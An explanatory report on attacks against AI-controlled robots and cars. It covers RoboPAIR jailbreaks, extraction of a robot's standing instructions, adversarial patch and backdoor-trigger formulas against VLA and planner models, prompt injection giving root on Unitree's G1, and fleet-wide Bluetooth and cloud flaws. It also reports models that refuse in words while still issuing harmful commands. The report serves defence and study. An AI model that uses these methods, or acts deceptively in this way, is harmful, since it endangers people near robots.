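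| PAIR, an automated method for chatbots | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

RoboPAIR automatically searches for wording that gets a robot to do harm. One language model writes a request and sends it to the robot's model. A second scores the reply from 1 to 10 for harm, and a third scores whether the robot could carry it out with the commands it has. The first model then uses the scores to revise its request, for up to ten rounds. PAIR, which doesn't check commands, did much worse because its requests often led the robot's model to write a story or a tutorial instead of moving the robot, or to call functions that the robot didn't have.

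The researchers had different access to each system. They could inspect all of Dolphins, which is open. They knew the standing instructions of the Jackal's planner but couldn't access the software that drives the wheels. They could reach the Go2's model only by voice, but they got it to recite its standing instructions, ran RoboPAIR on a copy of that setup, and then read the resulting requests into the robot's phone app. The CHAI method for making signs assumes the attacker knows such instructions, and the Go2 attack shows that an attacker can extract them from a commercial robot.

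RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 trials, but these repeated each of seven tasks five times, so they are much weaker evidence about a new task than 35 independent trials would be. Independent trials would put its true success rate above about 92%, with 95% confidence. The Dolphins figures also cover only written driving plans, which no vehicle carried out.

An attacker may not even need RoboPAIR. After the Go2 refused an order, the researchers asked again for the movements alone, and it complied in 34 of 35 trials. Any robot dog should obey requests such as walking forward a metre and sitting down, which are harmless unless it has something dangerous on its back. The refusal therefore depended on the user being honest about the purpose.

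The researchers also read out code that combined the Go2's built-in commands, and this got the robot to switch off its obstacle avoidance. It would then walk into whatever was in its path.

Jailbreaks designed for chatbots can work less often on robots than plain malicious orders. In *BadRobot* (2024), plain malicious orders worked 25% of the time on average in a digital test environment, while five types of chatbot jailbreak worked 1% to 14% of the time. The model might accept the request but stop responding as a robot controller, and so produce no usable action. Three attacks designed for robots succeeded 65% to 83% of the time.

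*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a failure that chatbots don't have, in which a model refuses in words but still outputs the harmful commands. A test that checks only the robot's reply would count this as a refusal.

The survey describes jailbreaking methods as resource-intensive and dependent on significant access to the target. That is true of some automated searches, but Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that RoboPAIR needed only days to defeat all three systems. The hand-written templates needed no search and worked in at least 30 of 35 trials on each system.

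The film-script result that Barez described in June 2026 probably comes from the same experiments, so the two accounts shouldn't count as independent evidence. Barez presents it as recent research with colleagues in the US. Their joint journal paper, *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), calls for layered guardrails that take account of context. But *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), an article from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory, attributes the result to earlier research that the paper cites. Barez also mentions a robot dog that picked out crowds as places for an explosive, which closely resembles one of the RoboPAIR tasks.

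Models newer than those from 2024 don't reliably refuse harmful orders either. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a test that the company Robocurve published in September. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a smaller model called MolmoAct2 controlled real two-armed robots and received orders for five hazardous tasks. They explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The robots didn't necessarily do the harm in the other trials, because they may have lacked the skill. Still, these models often don't refuse hazardous orders even when nobody tries to trick them.

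### Why a movement model may have no refusals to lose

MolmoAct2 is a VLA model, according to Y Combinator's description of Robocurve's work, and VLA models may have no way to refuse. OpenVLA, an open model that many researchers use, outputs seven values at each step. Three set the change in the hand's position, three set its rotation, and one opens or closes the gripper. A chatbot refuses by making the words of a refusal more probable than those of an answer. OpenVLA can't refuse this way because it outputs only movement values.

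The model could refuse by holding still, but it would have to learn when to do that from examples, and a typical robot recording pairs an instruction with the arm movements that carry it out. The VLM the developers started from may have been trained to refuse. They then train it to match the recorded movements, and nothing in that process preserves the earlier refusals.

Developers could add training examples in which a harmful instruction leads to no movement, or put a planner that can refuse in front of the VLA model. Without such a measure, a user doesn't need a jailbreak to make the model do harm, and the robot's limited skill may be the main obstacle.

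### Patterns computed from the model's weights

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, meaningless to people, that an attacker computes to cause a model to make mistakes. It exploits the specific values of the model's parameters (its weights), whereas the signs in the previous section work because the model can read them.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, computed patches against OpenVLA. For position and rotation, the model divides the range of possible movement in each direction into 256 small intervals and gives each one a probability. Neighbouring intervals differ so little that pushing the model from one to the next would hardly disturb the arm. The researchers therefore pushed it towards the extreme farthest from the correct movement. Slightly simplified, they looked for the patch δ that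 solves

minimise over δ: average of Σᵢ (sᵢ − fᵢ)², where sᵢ = Σ_b pᵢ(b) · b/256

Here i runs over the directions under attack, and pᵢ(b) is the probability that the model assigns to interval b when the patch is in the picture. sᵢ is the model's average choice on a scale from 0 to 1, and fᵢ is the end of that scale farther from the correct value. If the correct value is 0.4, then fᵢ is 1, and the squared gap between sᵢ and fᵢ is about 0.36 for an undisturbed model. A patch that moves half of the probability to the far end raises sᵢ to 0.7 and cuts the squared gap to 0.09.

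Anyone who has the weights can calculate how a small change in each pixel of the patch would affect this sum. Software changes all the pixels slightly to lower the sum, then repeats the calculation on other recorded pictures. It also rotates and slants the patch at random so that the finished pattern works from more than one angle.

In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch in view, 28.3% with a patch of random noise, and 100% with the strongest computed patch. These are averages over four groups of tasks with 500 trials each. An older kind of attack, which only pushes the model away from its correct answer, caused almost as many failures (99.8%). The new formula made the movements stray further, raising the average error in one direction from 14.1% to 21.0% of the largest possible error.

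The attacker needs the weights of a related model, but not necessarily of the exact one in the robot. Wang and colleagues also computed patches from the original OpenVLA and recordings of real robots, then tested them in the simulator on four versions of the model that had been trained further. The strongest patches still caused every task to fail. But all four versions descend from the same open model, so we can't infer from this experiment how well a patch would work on a robot whose model is secret and unrelated. Many developers build on open models, which exposes their robots to this kind of attack.

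The attack was weaker on a real robot arm, where it succeeded a little over 43% of the time in 100 trials of grasping, placing and handling objects. The arm used a single fixed webcam, so the view was steadier than it would be on a walking humanoid. Some of the patches looked very much like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA mistakes such patterns for part of an arm because it learned from too narrow a range of robots and camera positions.

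An attack counts as successful here if the robot fails its task, even by running out of time, so an arm that freezes would count the same as an arm that hits someone. The robot safety study *ANNIE* (2025) points out that an attack that only makes a robot fail or stall may not be a safety violation. Wang and colleagues did, however, see the real arm move erratically in ways they considered dangerous to people nearby. In their most controlled attack, they forced chosen parts of the output to zero, which restricted the arm's movement along an axis. Guiding a tool to a target would require much more control. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies the more dangerous aim of redirecting a whole movement.

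An attacker can apply the same method to the instruction by computing a string of characters, which looks like gibberish, to add to it. Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the software uses the weights to estimate which replacements would help, tries the most promising ones and keeps the best. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) notes that such strings often work for only one input, so the attacker has to compute a new one for the next request. An attacker can avoid this problem by planting a trigger during training.

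### Triggers planted during training

A developer can adapt a language model on a central server to robots in kitchens or warehouses without changing the model, by training a soft prompt, a short block of numbers that goes in front of every request. MuTRAP plants its backdoor in the soft prompt, not in the shared model. The attacker either supplies the training examples or trains the soft prompt for the robot's maker.

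The training has two aims, which in simplified form are

minimise over P: average of L[F(P, x), y] + average of L[F(P, x, τ), y*]

P is the soft prompt, F the unchanged model, x an ordinary request and y the correct plan for it. τ is the trigger and y* the attacker's plan. L measures how far the model's output is from the target plan. The first term keeps the robot working normally so that nobody becomes suspicious, and the second trains it to produce the harmful plan whenever the trigger appears.

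Al Nahian and colleagues first searched for two-token triggers that the model would respond to reliably, then added each one to 10% of the training examples. They tested seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using two triggers per model. The triggers produced 97.3% to 100% of the harmful steps that the attacker wanted. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of the output was free of those steps.

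The backdoored planners also remained about as useful as clean ones. In a simulator, their average success rate on six household tasks was two to seven percentage points higher than that of the clean planners, depending on the model. Individual tasks changed much more. One model's success rate at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success rate at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Because these changes went in both directions, they would look like ordinary variation between training runs, and a customer usually has no clean copy for comparison anyway.

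The team then put a backdoored planner in control of a real arm on a wheeled base. A toy knife, toy fruit, a cutting board and a toy hand lay on the table. According to *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026), the robot's normal plan was to find the apple, put it on the board, pick up the knife and cut the apple. When the request contained the trigger, the robot followed the same steps until the last one, when it made the cutting motion on the toy hand instead. This shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but it doesn't measure how often physical attacks succeed.

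MuTRAP works only if the attacker can take part in training the model and later get the trigger into a request. The first condition is plausible because many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one that a third party has trained, as Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, explains in Patel's *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (2026). The tests covered household tasks and small open models, so they don't show how large proprietary models would respond.

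### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Much of the same team developed a defence, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), and presented it alongside MuTRAP at the robotics conference IROS in October 2026. *PROTEA* uses a separate language model to judge a plan before the robot carries it out. It first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. It then goes through the plan one action at a time, using the model to check whether each action is harmful and updating a record of where everything is. The record is meant to catch harm that builds up over several steps, as when a robot puts medicine in a box and later throws the box away.

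For comparison, the researchers also gave the judge the whole plan and the full room description at once. They tested both methods on household plans, after inserting harmful behaviour into some of them. In this table, the false alarm rate is the share of alarms raised on harmless plans.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, single check | False alarms, single check | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | False alarms, PROTEA |
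|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 9.8% | 92.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 3.7% | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 7.1% | 94.6% | 31.1% |

With these three judges, PROTEA caught no more harmful plans than the simpler method, apart from a negligible difference on one model, and raised far more false alarms. Altaweel and colleagues found that a judge that sees one action at a time flags too many as malicious, including wasteful ones such as throwing away clean towels. PROTEA was more useful with three weaker judges, which caught 50.7% to 78.7% of the harmful plans in a single check and substantially more with the step-by-step method.

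The false alarms would be a bigger problem in a home, where almost every plan is harmless. Suppose a checker catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, the owner will see about 500 false alarms for each correct one and probably switch the checker off. The rates in the table don't show how often this would happen, because they depend on how many harmful plans the researchers included in the test.

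The test also had no category for directly injuring a person, the harm in the toy-knife demonstration. Its six categories cover fire, electrical hazards, damaged property, injured animals, lost belongings and poisoning or contamination. The researchers wrote the harmful behaviours by hand, without optimising them to fool the judge as a determined attacker would. PROTEA also relies on an accurate description of the room, and it can't stop an adversarial patch that disturbs the movement model after the plan has passed the check.

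### What testing would notice

Jailbreaks need the least access, because a user only has to be allowed to speak to the robot. They are also the easiest attacks for testers to find. A manufacturer that tried only plain orders on the Jackal would have seen one failure in 35 and might have concluded that its refusals worked. Repeating the orders without stating their harmful purpose would have corrected that impression in an afternoon and required no computing.

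An attacker needs the weights of the robot's model, or of a closely related one, to make a patch, and must then place it within the camera's view. Ordinary trials in cluttered rooms would probably not reveal the weakness, since a patch of random noise raised OpenVLA's failure rate by only about five percentage points. The manufacturer has the exact weights, so it can compute patches against its own robot before anyone else does.

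Backdoors are the hardest to find. Routine tests don't contain the triggers, and a tester is very unlikely to guess one, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers. But the tester may not need the exact trigger, because other words sometimes activate the backdoor too. When Al Nahian and colleagues planted ten triggers chosen without their search method, other words set off the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. With triggers optimised by the method, the figure was 2.5%. If every request with a random word added had an independent 2.5% chance of exposing the backdoor, 100 such requests would have a 92% chance of exposing it. The chances probably aren't independent, since some words resemble the trigger more than others, and an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses. Still, the test takes little effort, and a customer can run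 it without access to the weights or the training data.

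## How do ordinary software flaws and language control make each other worse?

Jailbreaks, planted signs and hidden triggers work only if they make the model produce a wrong plan or movement. An attacker who controls the robot's operating system can bypass the model and send commands straight to the motors. Security engineers were already familiar with the kinds of flaws that allow this, such as those in Bluetooth setup or cloud accounts, before robots ran on language models.

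If the software around a language model can run commands on the robot's computer, an attacker can also break into the operating system by talking to the robot and tricking the model. Researchers have demonstrated attacks in both directions on the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree.

### From a spoken sentence to root access

In December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao presented *Skynet Starter Kit* at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. They described how a single sentence, spoken or typed, gave them root access to the G1 robot, which means full control of its operating system. According to heise's *39C3*, the robot uses ChatGPT's language model to interpret spoken requests and turn them into actions. The researchers' prompt injection made the model issue operating-system commands, which the robot carried out with root privileges.

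Along with the model's confusion, the software between the model and the robot's computer contributed to the problem. It let the model respond to speech with operating-system commands, and it ran them with the highest privileges on the machine. A robot doesn't need such commands or privileges to walk, wave and answer questions.

The missing safeguard is least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions it needs. If the G1's language agent could only choose from a fixed list of movements, as the simulated LLaMAR system does, the same sentence could at worst cause unwanted movements. If the agent had to run commands but used an account with few permissions, the attacker would need a second flaw to get beyond those permissions. Neither measure requires a model that can reliably distinguish instructions from information, so manufacturers can adopt both now.

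Making the model harder to trick protects less here than it does against a jailbreak, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. With root access, they can install software that stays on the robot after the conversation ends. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, the attacker has an 88% chance of getting in within 20 attempts.

A person has to be within earshot to speak to a robot. Qu and colleagues got around this limit by combining the prompt injection with a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service, which gave them a path to complete control of any G1 connected to the internet, including its camera and speaker.

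They also took over the G1 without using its language model. According to heise, the link to the robot's hand-held remote control was unencrypted, and its authentication was weak enough for the team to get past by guessing. Unitree replied that it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware. In another demonstration, the team altered the G1's control software so that the robot punched a test dummy hard when it heard a codeword.

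### What an attacker can do with root access

An attacker with root access can insert commands between the planner and the motors. Refusal training, prompt warnings and plan checkers such as PROTEA all act earlier, so they can't stop those commands.

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes a write-up by Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who gained root access to a G1 in 2026. Laflamme writes that an attacker could, among other things, spy through the cameras and microphones, disable collision detection, or replace the AI models stored on the robot. He puts the robot's weight at about 90 pounds (41 kg), so it could seriously injure a child by walking into them.

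An attacker with root access could replace a stored model, which would have much the same effect as planting a backdoor but would not require access to the training. The attacker could also leave the model in place and change its input, for example by adding a line to the planner's standing instructions.

Root access to one robot can also help with attacks on others. The CHAI method for making signs requires the target's standing instructions, and an attacker needs a model's weights to compute an adversarial patch. Someone who buys a robot and gains root access to it can copy whatever it stores, then use that to design attacks on robots of the same make that they have never touched. They can't copy the weights this way if the model runs only in a data centre, although the standing instructions may still be on the robot.

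### Unitree's flaws from UniPwn to UniBLEed

During setup, many robots use Bluetooth to receive the local Wi-Fi network's name and password from the owner's phone. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a set of flaws in this step that let anyone within Bluetooth range gain root access to Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its Go2 and B2 robot dogs.

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the robots encrypted their Bluetooth messages but all used the same keys, which Makris had published in July. They had no sound way to confirm that a message came from the owner. They also passed the network details to the operating system without checking that they contained only a name and a password, so the system could run part of the text as a command. SQL injection exploits the same kind of flaw in databases, and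 the fix for both is well known. The same flaw affected both humanoids and robot dogs because all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them to users. Makris was worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing. He told IEEE Spectrum that the force had ignored the researchers' attempts to warn it.

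In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison with the industry average is not entirely reliable, because it lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, although the shared keys they report are hardcoded secrets. They also installed an AI hacking agent on the robot's own computer. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared attacks on Unitree's cloud, but the researchers did not launch them. A compromised robot can therefore be used to attack other computers, including those on a network that outsiders can't normally reach.

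In February 2026, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two ways to gain root access to the Go2, found by Laflamme and another researcher, Ruikai. The first worked because the robot accepted programs over its network without checking who had sent them. The second reached the same component in a later firmware version through the phone app's stored action sequences. That month, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reported that attackers could obtain the key protecting Unitree's firmware updates and alter an update so that a robot would still trust it. Nobody had publicly documented a way to deliver such an update.

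In August, Laflamme published UniBLEed, an attack on the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists as a separate model from the G1. This robot's setup was better protected than the one UniPwn had exploited. A nearby device could request the key to the robot's Bluetooth functions, but the robot sent the key encrypted, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. However, the cloud decrypted it for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. Once Laflamme had the key, he gained root access by exploiting an error in how the robot handled overlong Bluetooth messages.

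Unitree responded much better this time. It added the ownership check about two months after Laflamme's report and paid him a $5,000 bounty, and he described working with the company as close to ideal. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the check breaks the published attack but leaves a route open to anyone who already had the robot's key or an account linked to it. Closing that route requires new firmware. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, and it reportedly blocks the whole attack chain. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) notes that Laflamme has not checked this.

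The second flaw Laflamme found was in the service that runs the G1's chatbot. The service accepts files of background knowledge but didn't properly check where it was saving them. An attacker on the robot's network could use this to gain root access without interacting with the model. Language control therefore adds ordinary security risks as well as the risk of prompt injection, because it brings extra software with its own bugs. To prevent this attack, the chatbot service needed to authenticate the sender and restrict where it could write files, since limiting the model's privileges would not have stopped it.

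### Missing access control at other makers

The Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Operators can connect to it over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) warned that an attacker could impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control, because the robot neither encrypted its commands nor checked who had sent them.

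In July 2026, the institute published three more flaws, all in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw allowed an attacker on the local network to disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. An operator who relied on the app's emergency stop could not use it during such an attack. Neither advisory reported a fix, and both marked the flaws as not exploited.

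Unlike the Vision 60 flaws, those in Eiliko, a talking toy robot made by Energize Lab, involved a language model. Poor access control let an outsider change what the model said. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes an investigation by The Verge, in which the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

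Azdoufal could also change the robots' behaviour remotely. After he altered the memory and responses of a reporter's Eiliko, the robot got the reporter's name wrong, told the reporter that a car crash had killed their parents, and kept saying that the Earth is flat when challenged. Some of the model's safeguards still worked, and the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car. But in a later test, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

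A false entry in a model's memory has much the same effect as a planted sign, but the attacker can write it from anywhere and a camera doesn't have to be able to read it. An Eiliko can do harm mainly through what it says. In a robot with arms, the same access could change the robot's plan, since planners such as LLaMAR's read their stored memory along with the owner's order. Training the model to distrust notes in its surroundings might not help, because the system is built to rely on its memory.

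### How one flaw reaches a whole fleet

A flaw is wormable if a compromised machine can use it to compromise others without further help from the attacker. Makris and Finisterre described UniPwn this way, and Laflamme showed one G1 compromising another with UniBLEed. How far such an attack goes depends on R, the average number of robots that each compromised robot goes on to compromise. The expected number of new victims in round n is

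Rⁿ

as long as there are still enough vulnerable robots in range. If R is 3, the fifth round adds 243 robots. If R is below 1, the attack dies out after reaching 1/(1 − R) robots on average, counting the first, which makes two robots if R is 0.5.

R would be much higher in a warehouse with dozens of identical robots than on a street where two households each own one. Patching the robots and switching off Bluetooth reduce R. Laflamme tested the spread on only two robots in one room, which shows that R can be above zero but gives little evidence of its value in a real fleet.

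Attacks through a manufacturer's cloud work at any distance. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by the security company IOActive, describes a Hookii robotic lawnmower whose network credentials were the same in every unit. Starting from one mower, researchers found 267 others and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a similar problem in Shark's robot vacuums let an attacker use credentials from one vacuum to control others in the same cloud region. The researcher tested this only on two vacuums he had bought, but in 24 hours he saw replies of the kind linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers.

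Flaws in the cloud expose more robots at once but are quicker to repair. SharkNinja, which makes the vacuums, fixed its flaw without owners having to install anything, and Unitree could add its ownership check the same way. A flaw in a robot's own software lasts until each owner installs an update, and the weak radio link on the G1 will last as long as the hardware.

Shared flaws also undermine the usual protection against breakdowns, spare machines. Suppose a hospital has ten delivery robots, each out of order on 1% of days. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten are out on the same day is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. But if all ten have the same flaw, an attacker can stop them all with little more effort than it takes to stop one.

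Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advises Unitree owners to switch off Bluetooth and put the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network. These steps protect against strangers nearby and keep a compromised robot away from the owner's other devices. But a robot whose planner runs in a data centre has to stay online, so its owner still depends on the security of servers that someone else runs.

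### What counts of disclosed flaws can tell us

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, released a public database of known security flaws. It covers robots, drones and related AI software. The security company VicOne helped to build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis, which covers data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
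|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| Attackable over a network with no login or user action | 167 of 255 robot-specific | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 robot-specific | 49.8% |
| Could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 robot-specific | 31.8% |

Only eight of the 1,134 flaws required an attacker to touch the hardware, so locking a robot away would do little against most of them. About half of the robot flaws had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Manufacturers may have repaired some of the others without anyone confirming it. The figure for physical safety is the group's judgement of what could happen, not a count of attacks.

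These percentages don't measure how likely a robot is to be attacked. Each record describes one flaw, whether it affects ten machines or 100,000. The number of records also depends on where researchers look and what they can afford. A company that pays for reports tends to receive more of them than one that turns researchers away. The exoskeleton maker Hypershell turned away IOActive's team, saying it was not pursuing outside security research. An attacker also needs a motive, and stealing data or demanding a ransom may pay better than making a robot hit someone.

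Researchers made all the disclosures about Unitree, Ghost Robotics, Energize Lab, Hookii and Shark, and none describes a criminal injuring someone through a robot. IOActive, which sells security assessments and has studied robots since 2017, would have good reason to mention such a case. Its 2026 review instead cites its own demonstrations and an accident in which an industrial robot restarted and killed a woman at an Alabama factory. One demonstration in 2018 infected two SoftBank robot models with ransomware.

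This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. An injury caused by a hacked robot could look like a malfunction, especially if the attacker had root access and deleted the logs. Even if attacks have been rare, they could become more common, because robots are getting easier to attack. IOActive and Alias Robotics gave an AI agent three consumer robots and their product names, but no documentation. With some human guidance, it helped the team find 38 flaws, 16 of them critical. IOActive says such tools reduce weeks of work to hours. Both companies sell robot security, but others can check specific findings such as the manufacturers' missing passwords and shared credentials.

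Missing access control is common across manufacturers, but nearly all the public evidence on taking over humanoids comes from Unitree. UniPwn, UniBLEed and the Congress talk all concern its robots, and only the talk demonstrated speech leading to root access. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Few outsiders can buy an Atlas from Boston Dynamics or a Figure humanoid and take it apart, so the lack of published flaws in those robots isn't evidence that they are secure. heise notes that Boston Dynamics has presented detailed security plans for its robot dog, Spot, but plans are weaker evidence than an independent attempt to break in.

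## How exposed are self-driving cars?

Researchers have made driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars react to pedestrians and road signs that weren't there, and anyone can halt a robotaxi by stepping in front of it. Orders written on signs made the research system DriveLM drive on in about 82% of trials, but no one is known to have publicly demonstrated a written or spoken order taking over a robotaxi in passenger service. Robotaxis in service differ from such research systems in ways that should help protect them, but few outsiders can test them, and their makers keep many relevant details secret.

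### What drives the cars in service

Waymo's robotaxis do carry a VLM, as Weingarten's warning to Axios implied, but it doesn't steer the car on its own. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with three parts:

- The *sensor fusion encoder* combines data from cameras, LiDAR and radar to locate objects, quickly enough for emergency reactions.
- The *driving VLM*, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera data.
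- The *world decoder* takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car.

Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so the encoder alone might not detect a reason to avoid it. The VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls these signals "hints" and says they also help with a police officer's hand gestures. Waymo considers VLMs too slow for real-time control and too poor at judging space to drive alone.

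Two further parts of the system limit what a misled VLM could do. The car uses a detailed map as another input alongside its sensors. A separate AI-based validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo calls this layer independent, but in 2025 it also described the world decoder as producing signals for validating paths. Waymo hasn't explained how much the layer relies on those signals. If it relies on them heavily, a decoder error could affect both the path and the check.

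The role of text is also unclear. In slides from 2026, Waymo lists text prompts among the inputs to its foundation model, alongside cameras, LiDAR and radar, but doesn't say who writes the prompts or whether the version in the car accepts them. They may be used only outside the car, because the same model powers Waymo's simulator, where engineers use text to set conditions such as the weather.

Tesla uses cameras without LiDAR, radar or high-definition maps. According to Teslarati, its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, describes a single network that Tesla trains as a whole, from sensor input to driving controls. The newest version of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD), v15, reached early users in November 2026. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports that Tesla trained the upgraded image-processing software on millions of internet videos and also uses it in its robotaxis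 and its humanoid robot, Optimus. A picture that fools this software in a car might therefore fool it in a humanoid too. Tesla also claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions by drivers, but it hasn't published the baseline.

The British company Wayve trains one large network for the whole driving task. Its diagrams also show a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports no public details about it. The article argues that the designs of Waymo, Tesla and Wayve are more alike than their marketing suggests, and that Waymo's would be very similar to the other two without its sensor fusion encoder. That encoder is important for security because it gives the car measurements of distance and shape that a printed message can't change.

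Research models often lack such protection. Waymo's research model, EMMA, turns camera images directly into a path. Vanhoucke shows in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* that it also takes a driving command, such as "turn left", and the car's recent movements as text. EMMA is therefore much like the VLA models that control robot arms. Waymo judged that EMMA's poor spatial reasoning and heavy computing needs were obstacles to real-world use. A successful attack on a model like EMMA would be a reason to test the VLM in Waymo's cars, but it wouldn't show that the same attack could change where those cars go.

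### What each channel can change

A message that reaches a car may affect how it drives, where it goes or only what happens in the cabin. The table combines Tesla's privately owned cars, which have a voice assistant, with its robotaxis, which have remote staff.

| Channel | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Road signs and hand signals | Driving | Driving |
| Speech to the cabin assistant | Cabin, plus a request to pull over | Cabin and destination |
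| Remote staff | Answers and suggested paths, which the car can refuse | Path, destination, door locks and, at low speed, direct control |
| Ride requests | Destination | Destination |
| Software updates | Everything | Everything |
| Other road users | Driving | Driving |

**Signs and hand signals.** A self-driving car can't ignore signals from strangers, because some of those strangers are road workers or police officers. A map helps with permanent signs, because a stop sign stays on the map even if someone covers it. It helps much less with a forged temporary sign. Waymo gives a temporary stop sign as an example of something new that the car must handle as it drives.

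Extra sensors have a similar limit. LiDAR can show that a projected pedestrian has no body, but it can't determine whether a man in a high-visibility jacket has the authority to redirect traffic. The VLM interprets that scene from camera images.

**Speech in the cabin.** In August 2026, Google announced in *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) that riders in Waymo's newest vehicle could press an icon and talk to Gemini. The assistant holds a full conversation instead of accepting a fixed list of commands (Electrek, 2026), so its interface is open-ended, but it has few powers. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), riders can use it to adjust the cabin or request a stop, but it does not otherwise control movement or routing, and it receives no real-time driving data.

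If the software enforces those limits outside the model, a prompt injection could make the assistant mislead the rider or request an unwanted stop, but couldn't make the car run a red light. Unitree's G1 lacked this kind of restriction, known as least privilege. The restriction matters because attackers may know the assistant's standing instructions. According to Electrek, a version of them leaked while Waymo was still testing the assistant.

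Tesla's assistant, Grok, has more influence over the car. It can add and change navigation destinations, for example by finding a restaurant, according to release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.6.5* (2026). Electrek reported that by July it could also make calls, play music, adjust the climate and open the glovebox. If Grok reads web pages or reviews to choose a restaurant, an attacker could plant text there to sway its choice, much as a note on a table can influence a robot. The car would then drive normally to a place the attacker had picked, unless the driver noticed.

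Tesla plans to go further and let drivers direct FSD by voice. IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) reports that a Tesla owner asked to be able to tell FSD which lane or driveway to use, and Elluswamy replied that the company was working on it. The article's example of a future command is to turn left at a stop sign instead of going straight. In June, Elon Musk had predicted a release in about three months. Nedelea's November review of v15 mentions no such feature and describes a driver who had to switch to manual control to choose a different parking space. Once FSD accepts spoken commands, the car will need to refuse unsafe requests and recognise who is speaking, because a child in the back seat or a voice on the radio could also give an order.

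**Ride requests and routing.** Customers choose where a robotaxi goes, so a group with enough accounts could send many cars to the same narrow street without attacking any system. Each request would look legitimate. The operator can counter this by limiting how many cars it sends to one place.

Tesla's v15 also learns parts of its routes from where other Teslas drive, for now only near the start and end of a trip. In principle, a group of drivers could teach it a bad route by driving that route repeatedly. Tesla hasn't published how many trips that would take or how it filters out unusual ones. An owner can change some behaviour more directly. If a driver twice overrides the car's slowing for the same speed camera, the car saves that preference.

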